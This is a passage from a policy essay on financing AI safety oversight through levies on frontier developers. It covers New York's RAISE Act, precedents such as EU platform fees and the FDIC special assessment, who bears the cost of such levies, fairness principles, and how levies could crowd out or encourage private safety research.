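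The shock would be smaller if the state spent less on four firms than on five. For example, direct work on each firm, such as inspections and reviews of its incident reports, might cost $12 million, and shared expenses, such as testing methods and offices, might cost the other $40 million. DFS could charge each firm its own $12 million and divide only the $40 million by AI revenue. Birch would then pay $24 million at first. If Alder left, the budget would fall to $88 million once the office had stopped the work on Alder, and Birch's bill would rise to $36 million, a 50% increase instead of 100%. The savings would depend on how far the office could reassign or dismiss the staff who had inspected Alder, which would take time.

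A two-part charge also fits the view that a firm should pay for services it alone receives, but it takes a larger share of revenue from small developers. Fir would owe $12.8 million, or 0.64% of its AI revenue, while Alder would owe $32 million, or 0.064%. If inspecting a small developer costs as much as inspecting a large one, lawmakers have to decide whether the small developer or its competitors should cover that cost.

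### Cliffs and deductibles

The RAISE Act has a cliff threshold, so a frontier developer owes nothing until its revenue exceeds $500 million and then owes a full share. The effect of the cliff depends on how the bill is divided. If a sixth firm joined the five above with AI revenue of $501 million, a split by AI revenue would charge it about $500,000. Equal shares would charge it $16.7 million, or more than 3% of its revenue, for exceeding the threshold by $1 million, so it would do better to delay some sales until January.

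A deductible removes the jump. Each firm subtracts a fixed amount, D, from its revenue, and the state divides the budget in proportion to what is left. With a deductible of $500 million, the firm with $501 million would be charged on only $1 million and would owe about $1,000. Since the total has to stay the same, larger firms would pay more, but only slightly more at this deductible. Alder's bill would rise from $50 million to about $50.8 million, and Fir's would fall from $2 million to about $1.5 million.

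A larger deductible would shift more of the bill to Alder. At $5 billion, Fir would owe nothing and Alder would owe $57.7 million. The deductible therefore protects small firms but makes the funding more fragile, because the state relies even more on Alder. Lawmakers also need to limit each corporate group to one deductible, or Cedar could divide its AI business among several subsidiaries and claim it several times. New York's rule on affiliates would be enough to prevent this.

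Even with a deductible, a developer whose revenue passes New York's $500 million threshold would have to publish a safety framework and file quarterly summaries of the risks from its internal use of its own models. It would also face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These duties probably cost more than a share of a $10.4 million budget. Neither the jump in the levy nor the added duties at the threshold matter much to a fast-growing firm, because its revenue does not stay near the threshold for long. Anthropic's revenue was below the threshold in 2024 and more than nine times the threshold in 2025.

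The revenue test is more likely to cause trouble with developers that have no sales. At the end of October, State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced a second bill, RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, partly to catch well-funded companies that have not yet released a product, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). If the state kept dividing the cost of oversight by revenue, a company with no sales would owe nothing, and its rivals would pay for the officials who oversee it. A law that covers developers based on their spending needs to base the charge at least partly on spending too, or set a minimum fee.

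### What happened to similar charges in other industries

The European Union's fee for supervising very large online platforms is the closest precedent. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission oversees platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and recovers the cost from the companies that run them. The Commission starts from a budget, as New York does, and divides it among the companies according to their number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year.

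A company that made a loss therefore pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, complained that this left profitable companies to pay for the others. For AI, the same cap could leave nearly half of the bill unpaid. If Alder and Birch were losing money, Cedar would owe at most $45 million on a profit of $90 billion, Elm at most $10 million on $20 billion, and Fir at most $500,000 on $1 billion. The five firms would owe at most $55.5 million in total, and the state would have to find the other $44.5 million elsewhere. A cap based on revenue would protect small firms without exempting the two largest AI businesses.

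Meta and TikTok both took the Commission to court over their first bills. TikTok objected that the Commission had counted people twice if they used both a phone and a laptop, and both companies disputed the use of the whole group's income to calculate the cap. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions on a narrower ground. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in the decisions it sent to individual companies, but the law required a delegated act, a kind of general regulation. The court kept the fees in force temporarily and gave the Commission up to twelve months to adopt the method properly.

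Europe's fee survived, but the Commission spent almost two years defending bills it could have made much safer by writing the formula into the right document. New York is open to a similar challenge, because "pro rata" gives DFS even less guidance than the European law gave the Commission. A developer billed under an unpublished formula would have an obvious argument against the invoice. American courts would apply different rules, and New York's might accept the invoice. But DFS can set the formula by regulation under section 1429, and doing so before the first bills go out would take little effort.

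American tobacco fees show what happens when the law fixes the list of payers and the industry then changes. Congress created the fees in 2009 to fund the tobacco centre of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and since 2019 they have totalled $712 million a year. The FDA divides this total among six classes of product, including cigarettes, cigars and snuff, and then divides each class's amount among its manufacturers and importers by market share. It can take the figures it needs from the excise taxes the companies already pay, without measuring anything new.

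E-cigarettes are not one of the six classes, so their makers pay no fee, even though the FDA began to regulate them in 2016 and has since reviewed applications for millions of e-cigarette products. Cigarette and cigar companies therefore pay for the regulation of a competing product. The FDA has repeatedly asked Congress for the power to charge e-cigarette makers too. Another drawback is that Congress did not link the $712 million total to inflation or to the centre's workload.

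New York's law contains a smaller version of the same subsidy. Developers below the $500 million threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the office about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The office has to process those reports, but under section 1428 the large developers pay the whole cost of administering the Act. The subsidy matters little as long as few frontier developers earn less than $500 million, and it spares start-ups a bill they might struggle to pay.

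The subsidy would grow if dangerous capabilities spread to models that the law leaves out. Bores's original bill covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, but the final version dropped them, as MultiState notes. If a later law put these models under supervision without charging their makers, the tobacco problem would recur. It would be better for the law to require a share from every developer the office supervises, even if a deductible reduces that share to zero.

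The American bank charge of 2023 is a good model for that deductible. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the government protected all their depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit. This cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.3 billion. In November, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which manages the fund, adopted a special assessment to recover the money from other banks over eight quarters. It charged each bank about 0.134% a year on its uninsured deposits above $5 billion.

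A bank with $4.9 billion of uninsured deposits owed nothing, and one with $6 billion paid on only $1 billion, or about $1.3 million a year. If banks above the $5 billion threshold had been charged on all their uninsured deposits, the second bank would have owed about $8 million a year. Groups that owned several banks shared one $5 billion deductible. The FDIC expected 114 banking groups to pay, out of more than 4,000 banks, and expected groups with assets above $50 billion to cover over 95% of the total.

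The FDIC also measured deposits as they stood at the end of 2022, before the failures that led to the charge. A bank could not lower its bill by changing its business afterwards, so the marginal rate on new deposits was zero. Banks could still dispute what they had held on that date. In July 2023 the FDIC warned that some had revised their reported uninsured deposits downwards by wrongly leaving out deposits backed by collateral. A levy on AI revenue could face similar disputes, because AI revenue has a much less settled definition than a bank deposit.

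A fixed past date suits a single charge for a past loss, but it would not work for an annual assessment on AI developers, whose relative sizes can change completely within two years. New York's use of the previous calendar year still gives some of the same benefit, because by the time DFS announces a budget for 2027, companies will already have booked most or all of the revenue that could determine their shares.

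The FDIC did not know the final loss when it set the rate for the bank charge, so its rule allowed it to stop collecting early, extend the collection period or charge for a shortfall at the end. An AI office that estimates its costs in advance needs a similar way to correct its charges. If DFS collected $10.4 million and spent $9 million, it could credit the remaining $1.4 million to the same firms the following year, in proportion to what each had paid.

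### What changes when five firms pay

Collecting a levy from only a few firms takes very little work. DFS will have a register of every large developer, with named contacts, and must publish the list. It can send five invoices and deal directly with each finance department. A universal levy with 100,000 business payers would need a filing system, a small-business exemption and staff to pursue businesses that didn't know about the levy.

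Bargaining is also easier when only a few firms pay. A regulator can put a draft formula to all of them in one meeting and learn their objections within weeks. If the budget is fixed, a discount for one firm raises the others' bills, so they have reason to oppose it. If Alder persuaded the state to halve its $50 million bill, Birch would have to pay another $15 million and would presumably object. But all five firms have a common interest in a smaller budget, and a group that small can organise to demand one, which a regulator funded entirely by those firms would find hard to refuse.

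Lawsuits are more likely when only a few firms pay, because each has enough at stake to sue alone. In the example, dividing the bill by group revenue instead of AI revenue saves Alder $40 million a year and costs Cedar $50 million. If 100,000 businesses shared the same budget, the average bill would be $1,000, and no business would hire a lawyer over that, though a trade association might. Under New York's present budget, Alder's saving and Cedar's loss would be about a tenth as large, but still enough to pay for a court case, particularly if a company also hopes to weaken the rest of the Act.

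To escape the bill, a developer would have to stop serving New York customers. Moving its offices to New Jersey would not be enough, because the Act covers models that anyone develops, deploys or operates in New York. If Alder made 4% of its sales there, it would give up $2 billion of revenue a year to avoid a $50 million bill, so its threat to leave would not be very convincing. For Fir, the same 4% is only $80 million of revenue, and its profit on that might well be less than the $20 million it would owe under equal shares. Fir's threat would be believable, and the simplest way to remove it is to charge Fir in proportion to its sales, which would cut its bill to $2 million.

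The more serious danger is that a large payer might leave for reasons unrelated to the levy, such as a merger, bankruptcy or a dispute with the state over safety rules. A law could prepare for this and still keep the budget fixed by requiring a firm that leaves mid-year to pay its full share for that year, and by letting the office build up a reserve. If each of the five firms had paid an extra 10% for five years, the office would hold $50 million, enough to replace Alder's contribution for a year while it reset the budget and the remaining shares.

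Averaging revenue over three years would also soften sudden changes, but it would favour whichever firm was growing fastest. Anthropic's average for 2023 to 2025 was about $1.7 billion, little more than a third of its 2025 revenue, and its slower-growing rivals would have paid the difference. A reserve is better because it protects the office if it loses a payer, without changing how firms divide the bill in an ordinary year.

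## Who bears the cost, and which scheme is fairer?

A levy's formula determines which companies pay it, but its fairness depends on who ends up bearing the cost. A developer can recover the levy by charging customers more or by paying staff and suppliers less, and whatever it can't recover reduces its owners' returns.

### How a levy reaches customers

In a competitive market, customers bear this share of a levy:

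supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price, and "absolute" means ignoring the minus sign. Suppose that when the price of tokens rises by 1%, sellers offer 3% more and customers buy 1% fewer. Customers then bear 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of a levy. If a million tokens cost $10 and the government charges sellers $1 per million, customers will pay about $10.75 and sellers will keep about $9.75.

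The sellers' share of the levy is likely to shrink over time. If this year's data centres are full, a levy doesn't change how many tokens they can produce or what customers will pay for them, so the owners bear most of it. In later years the owners can respond by building less, which makes capacity scarcer and raises the price customers pay.

The formula also assumes that no seller is large enough to set the price. Glen Weyl and Michal Fabinger's *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (2013) shows that where a few sellers have market power, the result also depends on how hard they compete and on the shape of the demand curve. Suppose a single seller has costs of $4 per unit, and its sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, reaching zero at $16. Its most profitable price is $10. A $1 levy raises that to $10.50, so customers bear half. Suppose another single seller has costs of $5 per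 unit, and its customers always buy 2% less when the price rises by 1%. Its most profitable price is twice its costs, so a $1 levy raises the price from $10 to $12, an increase of twice the levy.

A targeted levy is harder to pass on if the companies that owe it have exempt rivals. In a standard model where firms choose how much to sell, unit costs are constant and demand is a straight line, the price rises by the levy multiplied by the number of firms that owe it, divided by one more than the total number of firms. If all five firms in a market owe $1 per unit, the price rises by 5/6 of a dollar, or 83 cents. If five exempt firms join them, it rises by 5/11, or 45 cents. The liable firms absorb the other 55 cents and lose sales, while the exempt firms keep the full 45-cent increase. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) describes a similar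 response to American tariffs, with domestic producers raising their markups once imports cost more. The indirect effects took nine to twelve months to take full effect.

A levy on pure profit, or a fixed sum, is harder to pass on to customers in the short run. Suppose a company earns a profit of $100 million at its best price and $98 million at a higher one. A 5% profit levy leaves it with $95 million at the first price and $93.1 million at the second, while a fixed bill of $2 million leaves it with $98 million or $96 million. Under either levy, the company earns more by keeping its original price. An assessment in which firms split a fixed total in proportion to revenue falls between a fixed sum and an ordinary revenue levy, because a large firm's marginal rate is well below its average rate.

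This theory may not hold for AI because it assumes that a company already charges its most profitable price. A developer that has kept prices low to win customers could raise them to cover a tax bill. Ordinary profit taxes also take part of the return that investors require, not only pure profit. Between 2011 and 2016, France temporarily raised corporate tax on companies with turnover above €250 million. In *Corporate Taxation, Prices, and Inequality*, Laffitte finds that these companies passed a significant part of the increase into prices, employed fewer people, especially in low-paid jobs, and reduced their assets by up to 10% after the second increase.

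### What happened after digital services taxes

The closest evidence comes from the digital services taxes that several countries charge on the revenue of large technology companies. Britain takes 2% of what search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users, and France, Italy and Spain charge 3% on a similar range of services. In Britain, 18 corporate groups paid the tax in 2020–21, and about 90% of the money raised came from five companies.

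Amazon warned France in 2019 that it would have to pass on a tax based on revenue rather than profit, according to ESM Magazine's *Amazon Says French Digital Tax Will Hit Consumers, Small Firms*. In Britain it absorbed the tax while Parliament was passing the law, then raised several fees for marketplace sellers by 2% from September 2020. ITPro's *How tech firms are responding to the UK's Digital Services Tax* reported that Google would add a 2% fee to British advertisers' invoices that November, while some other companies absorbed the cost. Meta paid the taxes itself for years, but in 2026 it announced fees of 2% to 5% from 1 July, so an advertiser buying $100 of ads shown in Italy would pay $103 before VAT, according to Accounting Today's *Meta hikes fees for advertisers to cover Europe's digital taxes*.

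A surcharge on an invoice doesn't prove that the customer bears the tax. Meta sells most of its advertising by auction, so advertisers could respond to a 3% fee by bidding about 3% less, in which case Meta would bear most of the tax.

Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026), in *Navigating the Amazon*, offer better evidence because they follow the cost through to retail prices. They find that Amazon raised its fees by roughly the full amount of the tax in most countries, and that sellers passed most of the increase on to shoppers. The 2025 version of the paper put the average fee increase at half the tax, but results varied widely by country. It used Germany, which has no such tax, as a comparison and estimated that Amazon's storage and delivery fees rose by 2.5% in France, 2.4% in Spain and 6.8% in Britain. The estimated rise of 1.6% in Italy was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The British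 figure is more than three times the tax rate, so it probably includes other costs.

To measure the effect on shoppers, Langenmayr and Muddasani compared the price of the same product from a marketplace seller, whose fees are subject to the tax, and from Amazon itself, whose direct sales are not. In France, Spain and Britain, the marketplace price rose by between 1.1 and 2.7 times the tax. They suggest that rounding and changes in other Amazon fees partly explain why prices rose by more than the tax. The tax had no measurable effect on book prices in France and Spain, where the law fixes the price of new books, so the cost fell on someone in the book trade.

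Other studies find that less of the cost reaches consumers. According to *Incidence of Platform Fees* (Tsai, 2021), consumers paid about 45% of two ordinary increases in Amazon's seller fees. *Shrouded Sin Taxes* (2024) finds that betting agencies passed on a growing share of a tax on online sports betting during its first year, after which the share stayed at around 80%. *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) still calls the incidence of digital services taxes uncertain, but finds that imports of digital services fell after countries adopted the taxes, which is consistent with higher prices. The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) notes that some companies passed on part of the cost. It also shows that more people used the taxed services in 2024 than in 2019, but says this growth is not conclusive evidence about the tax.

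A seller's bargaining power also seems to affect who bears the cost. A Canadian manufacturer told The Logic that Amazon, the online marketplace his business depended on, had passed Canada's tax on to him, while the others he sold through had not. An AI developer whose model runs much of a customer's software is in a similar position to Amazon, and could probably pass on a levy more easily than a developer that competes with free models for simple tasks.

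Customers would probably bear more than half of a revenue or token levy on AI within a year or two. At 0.1% of revenue the amounts would be tiny, but politicians should not promise that the five companies alone would pay.

### Four principles of fairness

The argument that those who create the risk should pay has three premises: frontier models expose people to dangers they did not agree to, developers control those dangers through what they train and release, and anyone who imposes a danger on others should pay to control it. If all three hold, frontier developers should pay for oversight of their models. The second premise is the weakest, because the companies that use a model also affect the harm it does.

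A targeted levy is arguably fairer for catastrophic risks. Under a universal levy, an accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot would help pay to control a danger he did almost nothing to create. If developers pass a targeted levy on to customers, the accountant still pays a little. Faivre and Cen see higher prices as useful in a corrective levy, but a rate of 0.1% would hardly reduce demand. A universal levy suits harms that arise from everyday use, such as biased hiring software, though it charges careful and careless users alike.

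**Those who benefit should pay.** The premises are that oversight benefits identifiable people, that someone can roughly measure how much, and that people should pay in proportion to what they gain. An audit that allows a developer to sell its model benefits the developer, which supports a targeted levy. Better methods for testing models' reliability help every business that buys AI, which supports a universal one. But preventing a catastrophe also benefits people who never use AI, so the benefit principle supports funding that work through general taxation rather than either kind of levy.

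**Those most able to pay should pay.** A dollar is a smaller sacrifice for a rich person than for a poor one. Companies don't make sacrifices in this sense, so the comparison has to be between the people who bear the cost. A levy on five huge companies can fall on people who aren't rich, because the companies may pass it on to customers, including freelancers and small charities. A universal levy can be passed on too, and it adds the cost of filing returns. Britain lets services with operating margins below 2.5% calculate their digital services tax on another basis. This protects unprofitable services, but you can't tell from a thin margin whether a company's owners are rich.

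A levy paid in shares does better by this standard. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that shareholders, the people most able to pay, would bear most of the Sanders levy. They are probably right about the first transfer of shares, because the owners have already made their investments and can't undo them. Their argument is weaker for the bill's claim on shares that companies issue later, because employees paid in shares and new investors would expect better terms to make up for the government's half.

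**Two companies that are the same in every respect that justifies the levy should owe the same amount.** The British digital services tax fails this test. As ITPro's *Amazon looks set to dodge UK Digital Services Tax* explained, a small trader who sells a kettle through Amazon pays higher fees because of the tax, while Amazon can sell the same kettle itself without owing the tax. A cliff threshold like New York's fails in a similar way when two developers with equally capable models fall on opposite sides of it.

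A universal levy avoids that boundary but creates another, between AI and other software. If one company screens job applicants with AI and another uses older software, only the first pays, although applicants may be no safer with the second. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin makes a broader objection to special AI taxes. He told Bloomberg Government that AI is only a new way to generate income and consumption, which governments already know how to tax. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, also prefers general taxes on consumption. Their objection is persuasive against a levy that funds general spending, but less so against a charge for supervision, because frontier models need supervision that most software doesn't.

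A targeted levy is the fairer way to fund supervision of frontier models. Developers have more control over the main risks than their customers do, and neither the benefit principle nor ability to pay clearly favors a universal levy. Customers would probably bear much of the cost in either case, but a targeted levy would spare small businesses the paperwork. If 100,000 businesses each spent $200 on filing, a levy that raised $100 million would cost them another $20 million in paperwork. A broader levy or general taxation would be fairer for research that helps all users of AI.

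### Five hard cases

A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and lets anyone download it for free owes nothing under a revenue levy. Yet it may create more risk than a rival that sells access, because it can't recall copies and users can remove the safeguards. It should therefore pay a share based on its training compute, or at least a minimum fee. Since it charges nobody for the model, its owners would bear that cost, or it might stop releasing models. Ability to pay matters, because a company with a large advertising business can afford the fee and a university group living on grants may not. A public grant could cover the university's fee, since its model would still need supervision. A universal levy on sales would collect money from companies that run the free model for paying customers, even though they did not decide to release it.

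The case for charging a small firm that fine-tunes a large model, meaning that it trains the model further on its own data, is usually much weaker. Suppose the firm buys $1 million of access to a model, trains it on legal documents and sells the result for $5 million. Under a 0.1% targeted levy, it would owe nothing directly but might pay the developer $1,000 more. Under a universal levy at the same rate without deductions, it would owe another $5,000 itself. The Tax Foundation criticises digital services taxes for the same kind of double charging. Teaching a model contract law adds little danger. Removing its safeguards would create a serious risk, but liability or an outright ban would deal with that better than a $5,000 levy.

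A laboratory that already spends heavily on safety can argue that it should pay a smaller levy than its rivals. Suppose two developers each sell $20 billion of AI services and each owe a levy of $20 million, but the first spends $2 billion on safety and the second $200 million. If the levy pays for inspections, the first has a strong claim to a discount only if its models take less time to inspect. Its claim is much stronger if the levy pays for shared research and it already publishes research that everyone can use, because it would be paying for the same public good twice. It should have to show that outsiders can use the work. A credit for such spending would also change what companies choose to study.

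A hospital that spends $1 million a year on AI to read scans would pay about $1,000 more if developers passed on the whole 0.1% levy. If the levy followed Korinek and Lockwood's distinction between final services and productive inputs, which they repeat in Brookings' *Future tax policy*, the hospital would be exempt because its AI is a productive input. That exemption may be efficient, but it is hard to defend as fair. In an illustration from TaxProf Blog, somebody who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter is charged, while somebody who uses it to build an advertising campaign is not. If insurers or the government fix the hospital's fees, it can't raise its prices to recover the cost, just as the booksellers in France and Spain can't. Lawmakers could easily exempt hospitals from a universal levy on users. Under a targeted levy, an exemption would help only if the developer had to charge hospitals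 less, and enforcing that could cost more than the $1,000 at stake.

Users abroad may pay towards a levy and receive none of the proceeds. If half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's $110 billion of revenue came from other countries, a 0.1% American levy on worldwide sales could cost foreign customers up to $55 million a year. These customers could not vote on the levy, and many live in poorer countries. They would still benefit if an American agency made models safer before release or published its research, since a clinic in Nairobi may use the same model as one in Boston. This benefit might justify charging them a small amount, but not the rate Americans pay.

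The American government could charge the levy only on sales to domestic customers. Raising $100 million would then take a rate of 0.18% instead of 0.09%. People and companies abroad could still bear some of the cost. Meta's advertising fees depend on where the audience is, not where the advertiser is, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Meta to charge advertisers a fee to offset Europe's digital taxes*. A Kenyan safari company that advertises to Italians would therefore pay a fee that covers an Italian tax.

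### The public's claim on AI's gains

Some supporters of AI taxes argue that the public is owed a share because it helped to build the technology. Developers relied on government-funded research and trained their models on the writing, pictures and code of millions of people, often without asking. They say people who supply something essential deserve part of the gains, and there are far too many of them to pay one by one, so the government should collect on their behalf. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, use the unauthorised copying of creative works to support their one-time levy, paid in shares.

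The factual part of this argument is sound. Faivre and Cen report that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 240 billion unique tokens for OpenAI's earlier GPT-3. It is harder to show that contributing data entitles people to a share of the proceeds. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use. Authors may still have a moral claim, but the fact that their work was essential does not determine how large their share should be. Chips and engineers are essential too, and the contributors can't each claim the whole value of the model.

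A more serious objection to using this argument for a safety levy is that it supports a different kind of tax. Drug companies and satellite navigation firms also profit from publicly funded research, so that part of the argument justifies taxing profits in general. Faivre and Cen mention dependence on public research as a reason to tax unusually high profits in any industry. The claim about training data is more specific to AI, but it better supports payments to authors and artists, or a dividend for every citizen, than a grant for an evaluation laboratory. It also has no connection with danger. A developer could build a very dangerous model and owe nothing because it bought all its training data, but a small company that copied websites to build a harmless model would owe a share.

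Supporters can answer that the public may spend its share however it likes, including on safety, but spending it on safety would need a separate justification. A more modest version of the claim is more convincing. Taxpayers have already supplied research and data, so they can reasonably object to paying for the supervision of companies that profited from those contributions. That is a good reason to charge developers for the cost of supervision, but not to charge them more.

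## How would a levy change what firms do about safety?

Companies can react both to the levy they pay and to what the government buys with the money. A levy on revenue does not reward careful conduct, because a developer's bill depends only on its sales. Testing its models for longer before release would not lower the bill, and if the extra testing attracted cautious customers who spent another $1 billion, a 0.1% levy would add $1 million to it.

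A levy on compute can make safety work slightly more expensive, because researchers need compute to study how models fail. At 1%, a developer that uses $500 million of compute for safety experiments would owe $5 million on it. Lawmakers could exempt that compute, but developers would then want to label as much of their work as possible "safety research".

Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the profits of generative AI may do little to change how developers collect training data, whereas an exemption for developers that pay creators would reward that change directly. Likewise, a levy changes what firms do about safety only if safer conduct reduces the amount they owe.

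### What a corrective rate would need

For a catastrophic risk, the correct charge is the increase in the probability of a disaster multiplied by the disaster's cost. Nobody can measure that increase, so the table shows how much the charge on a single training run varies with it, assuming the disaster would cost $10 trillion.

| Increase in probability from one training run | Correct charge |
|---|---|
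| 1 in 10 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion |

A frontier developer would hardly notice the first charge, and the third would probably stop most large training runs.

The charge also has to fall when a developer takes precautions. If better containment cut the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the charge should drop from $100 million to $10 million, giving the developer a $90 million incentive to install it. A charge on compute alone would stay at $100 million. Faivre and Cen cite this as a general limit of corrective taxes, which work badly when the state can't account for everything that affects the expected harm.

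A regulator that could measure each model's danger well enough to set the right charge could also require precautions directly. For catastrophic risks, a requirement seems better. Faivre and Cen note that a firm may treat a corrective tax as a fee and continue the activity as long as it is profitable. That is tolerable for a data centre's water use, where the aim is only to reduce use. It is much harder to accept for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because no payment would repair the damage.

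*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a theoretical model in which developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. Jensen (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, finds that subsidising a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often makes the outcome safer, but subsidising one that cares only somewhat more can often do harm. One plausible reason is that the subsidy makes the favoured developer a closer competitor, so its rivals move money from safety to performance. A discount on a compute levy for slightly safer developers would be a subsidy of this kind. The result comes from a model, not from data, but it is a reason to be careful with small discounts.

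### How public research can displace private research

Spending the levy revenue on safety research seems more promising, because developers tend to underfund research that competitors could copy for free. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) adds that where safety attracts customers, a company also has a reason to keep its discoveries to itself, and calls this the appropriability problem.

A levy that pays for the missing research may still add nothing to the total, because firms may cut their own spending in response. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that when people contribute voluntarily to something they all share, moving a small amount of wealth from one contributor to another leaves the total contribution unchanged. In the version for government spending, public provision displaces private provision one for one. The University of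 Pisa's *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) traces this version to the economist Peter Warr.

The effect is easiest to see with two firms that have 10 units of money each. Each decides how much to give to shared safety research and keeps the rest. Its payoff is what it keeps multiplied by the total amount of research, so it wants some of both. If a firm gives g and its rival gives h, the firm's payoff is:

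(10 − g) × (g + h)

The firm does best by giving 5 when its rival gives nothing, and half a unit less for every unit its rival gives. The two firms settle at 3.33 each, for a total of 6.67. Each keeps 6.67 and has a payoff of 44.4. Both would be better off giving 5 each, for a payoff of 50, but either one could then gain by cutting back while the other kept giving 5.

Now the government takes 2 units from each firm and spends all 4 on the same research. Each firm has 8 left and sees that 4 units of research are already funded. It cuts its voluntary contribution by the amount of the levy, from 3.33 to 1.33, so total research funding stays at 6.67.

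| Levy on each firm | Voluntary contribution by each | Total research | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 44.4 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 6.67 | 44.4 |
| 3.33 | 0 | 6.67 | 44.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 7 | 0 | 14 | 42 |

The levy adds research only when it exceeds what the firms were already giving, because they can't cut their voluntary contributions below zero. A levy of 5 on each firm brings the total to 10, the best outcome for both. A levy of 7 leaves them worse off than no levy, although people outside the firms might still want the extra research.

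With five firms the shortfall is worse, but a smaller levy is enough to raise the total. Each firm voluntarily gives only 1.67, for a total of 8.33, while the best total for the five would be 25. Any levy above 1.67 per firm therefore adds to the total.

The result also affects the choice between a targeted and a universal levy. If the government takes 3 units from only one of the two firms, that firm cuts its contribution by 3, its rival changes nothing, and total research stays at 6.67. If the government instead raises 4 units from businesses that use AI and have never paid for safety research, the developers reduce their contributions from 3.33 to 2 each, and total research rises to 8. Only 1.33 of the 4 units add to research, and the other 2.67 replace money the developers would have spent, so a universal levy can subsidise the developers.

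The displaced share could be even larger for real companies. Both firms in the example respond to the outside money partly by giving a little more, because it makes them effectively richer. A company that can easily raise capital may not react that way. It might fund research until the last dollar brings in a dollar of benefit, and cut its own spending by a full dollar for every dollar others spend.

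### When displacement would be incomplete

Ley's *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1996), an exposition of the theory, sets out the main assumptions the example depends on. Each contributor takes the others' contributions as given, a unit of research always costs the same, contributors want both more research and more money when they get richer, and no contributor loses more than it was giving. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, stress that the result also fails if the policy involves people who were giving nothing or makes a contributor stop giving.

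The example also assumes that a firm cares only about the total amount of research, not who did it. This is doubtful for an AI laboratory. Its own safety team learns how its models fail, trains its staff and helps it win customers. A published university paper does much less of that. If each firm counts its own research twice in the payoff, it gives 4 units voluntarily, for a total of 8. A levy of 2 units per firm cuts each voluntary contribution by 1.6 instead of 2, and the total rises to 8.8. The levy takes 4 units from the firms and adds only 0.8 units of research, which is poor value.

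Displacement is much weaker if the government funds a different kind of research from the firms. Suppose the firms fund ways to make models reliable, the levy funds independent tests for dangerous capabilities, and a firm's payoff is the money it keeps multiplied by the amount of each kind of research. A levy of 2 on each firm then lowers each firm's own contribution only from 3.33 to 2.67, because the firm has less money. Total research rises from 6.67 to 9.33. Public work can even encourage private work. If a levy paid for a shared test that cut the cost of checking a model from $10 million to $2 million, some developers would probably run checks they now skip.

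*Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) finds that when there are several public goods, voluntary contributions typically provide too little overall and in the wrong mix. Public money could correct the mix by funding research that companies neglect, such as methods for finding faults that would delay a product.

Two other results make precise predictions unwise. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that public spending need not fully displace private spending when contributors consider how their own decisions change prices. A handful of developers competing for the same few researchers might well do this. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors don't know each other's circumstances, public spending can displace a smaller, equal or larger amount of private spending. Their assumption seems realistic for AI companies, which publish little about their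 safety budgets.

Small levies are the most exposed to displacement. Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel write in *Racing to Safety* that AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. A developer with sales of $50 billion might spend $20 billion on capabilities and a hundredth of that, $200 million, on safety. It would owe $50 million under a 0.1% levy on sales. If the levy funded the same kind of safety work, the developer could offset the whole payment by cutting its safety budget by a quarter.

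Government testing is less prone to this problem than research grants, since developers rarely pay for inspections of their rivals. Testing also affects conduct more directly, because a company that expects outside experts to find a dangerous flaw has a reason to find it first, provided the experts are independent enough to report it.

### Credits, penalties and recycled revenue

The alternative is to make the amount a firm pays depend on what it does. Eyal (who now publishes as Eyal-Cohen) and Arbel proposed a plan of this kind in 2025, and TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* reproduces their outline of its four parts:

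- *Research credits.* Companies would pay less tax if they spent money on verifiable safety work, such as research on whether models do what their developers intend, or tests against deliberate attacks.
- *Consumer credits.* People and businesses would get a tax reduction for buying AI products that meet safety standards.
- *Penalties.* Companies that broke the standards would pay escalating surcharges and could have to return earlier credits.
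- *Recycled revenue.* Money from the penalties would pay for independent safety research and better benchmarks.

Their model for the first part is the American tax credit for orphan drugs, treatments for diseases too rare to attract ordinary investment. Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed how they spent the next dollar. He thinks frontier developers have the same problem. A research director choosing between two projects might pick the safety project if the government paid part of the cost.

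Consumer credits would be by far the most expensive part. Arbel gives the example of a 10% credit on each token from a certified model. If half of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $110 billion in revenue qualified, the credits would cost $5.5 billion a year, 50 times what a 0.1% levy would raise from the two companies. That levy could fund a credit of only 0.2%, which would persuade few customers to switch. Once every large developer had a certificate, the credit would also no longer give customers a reason to choose one over another.

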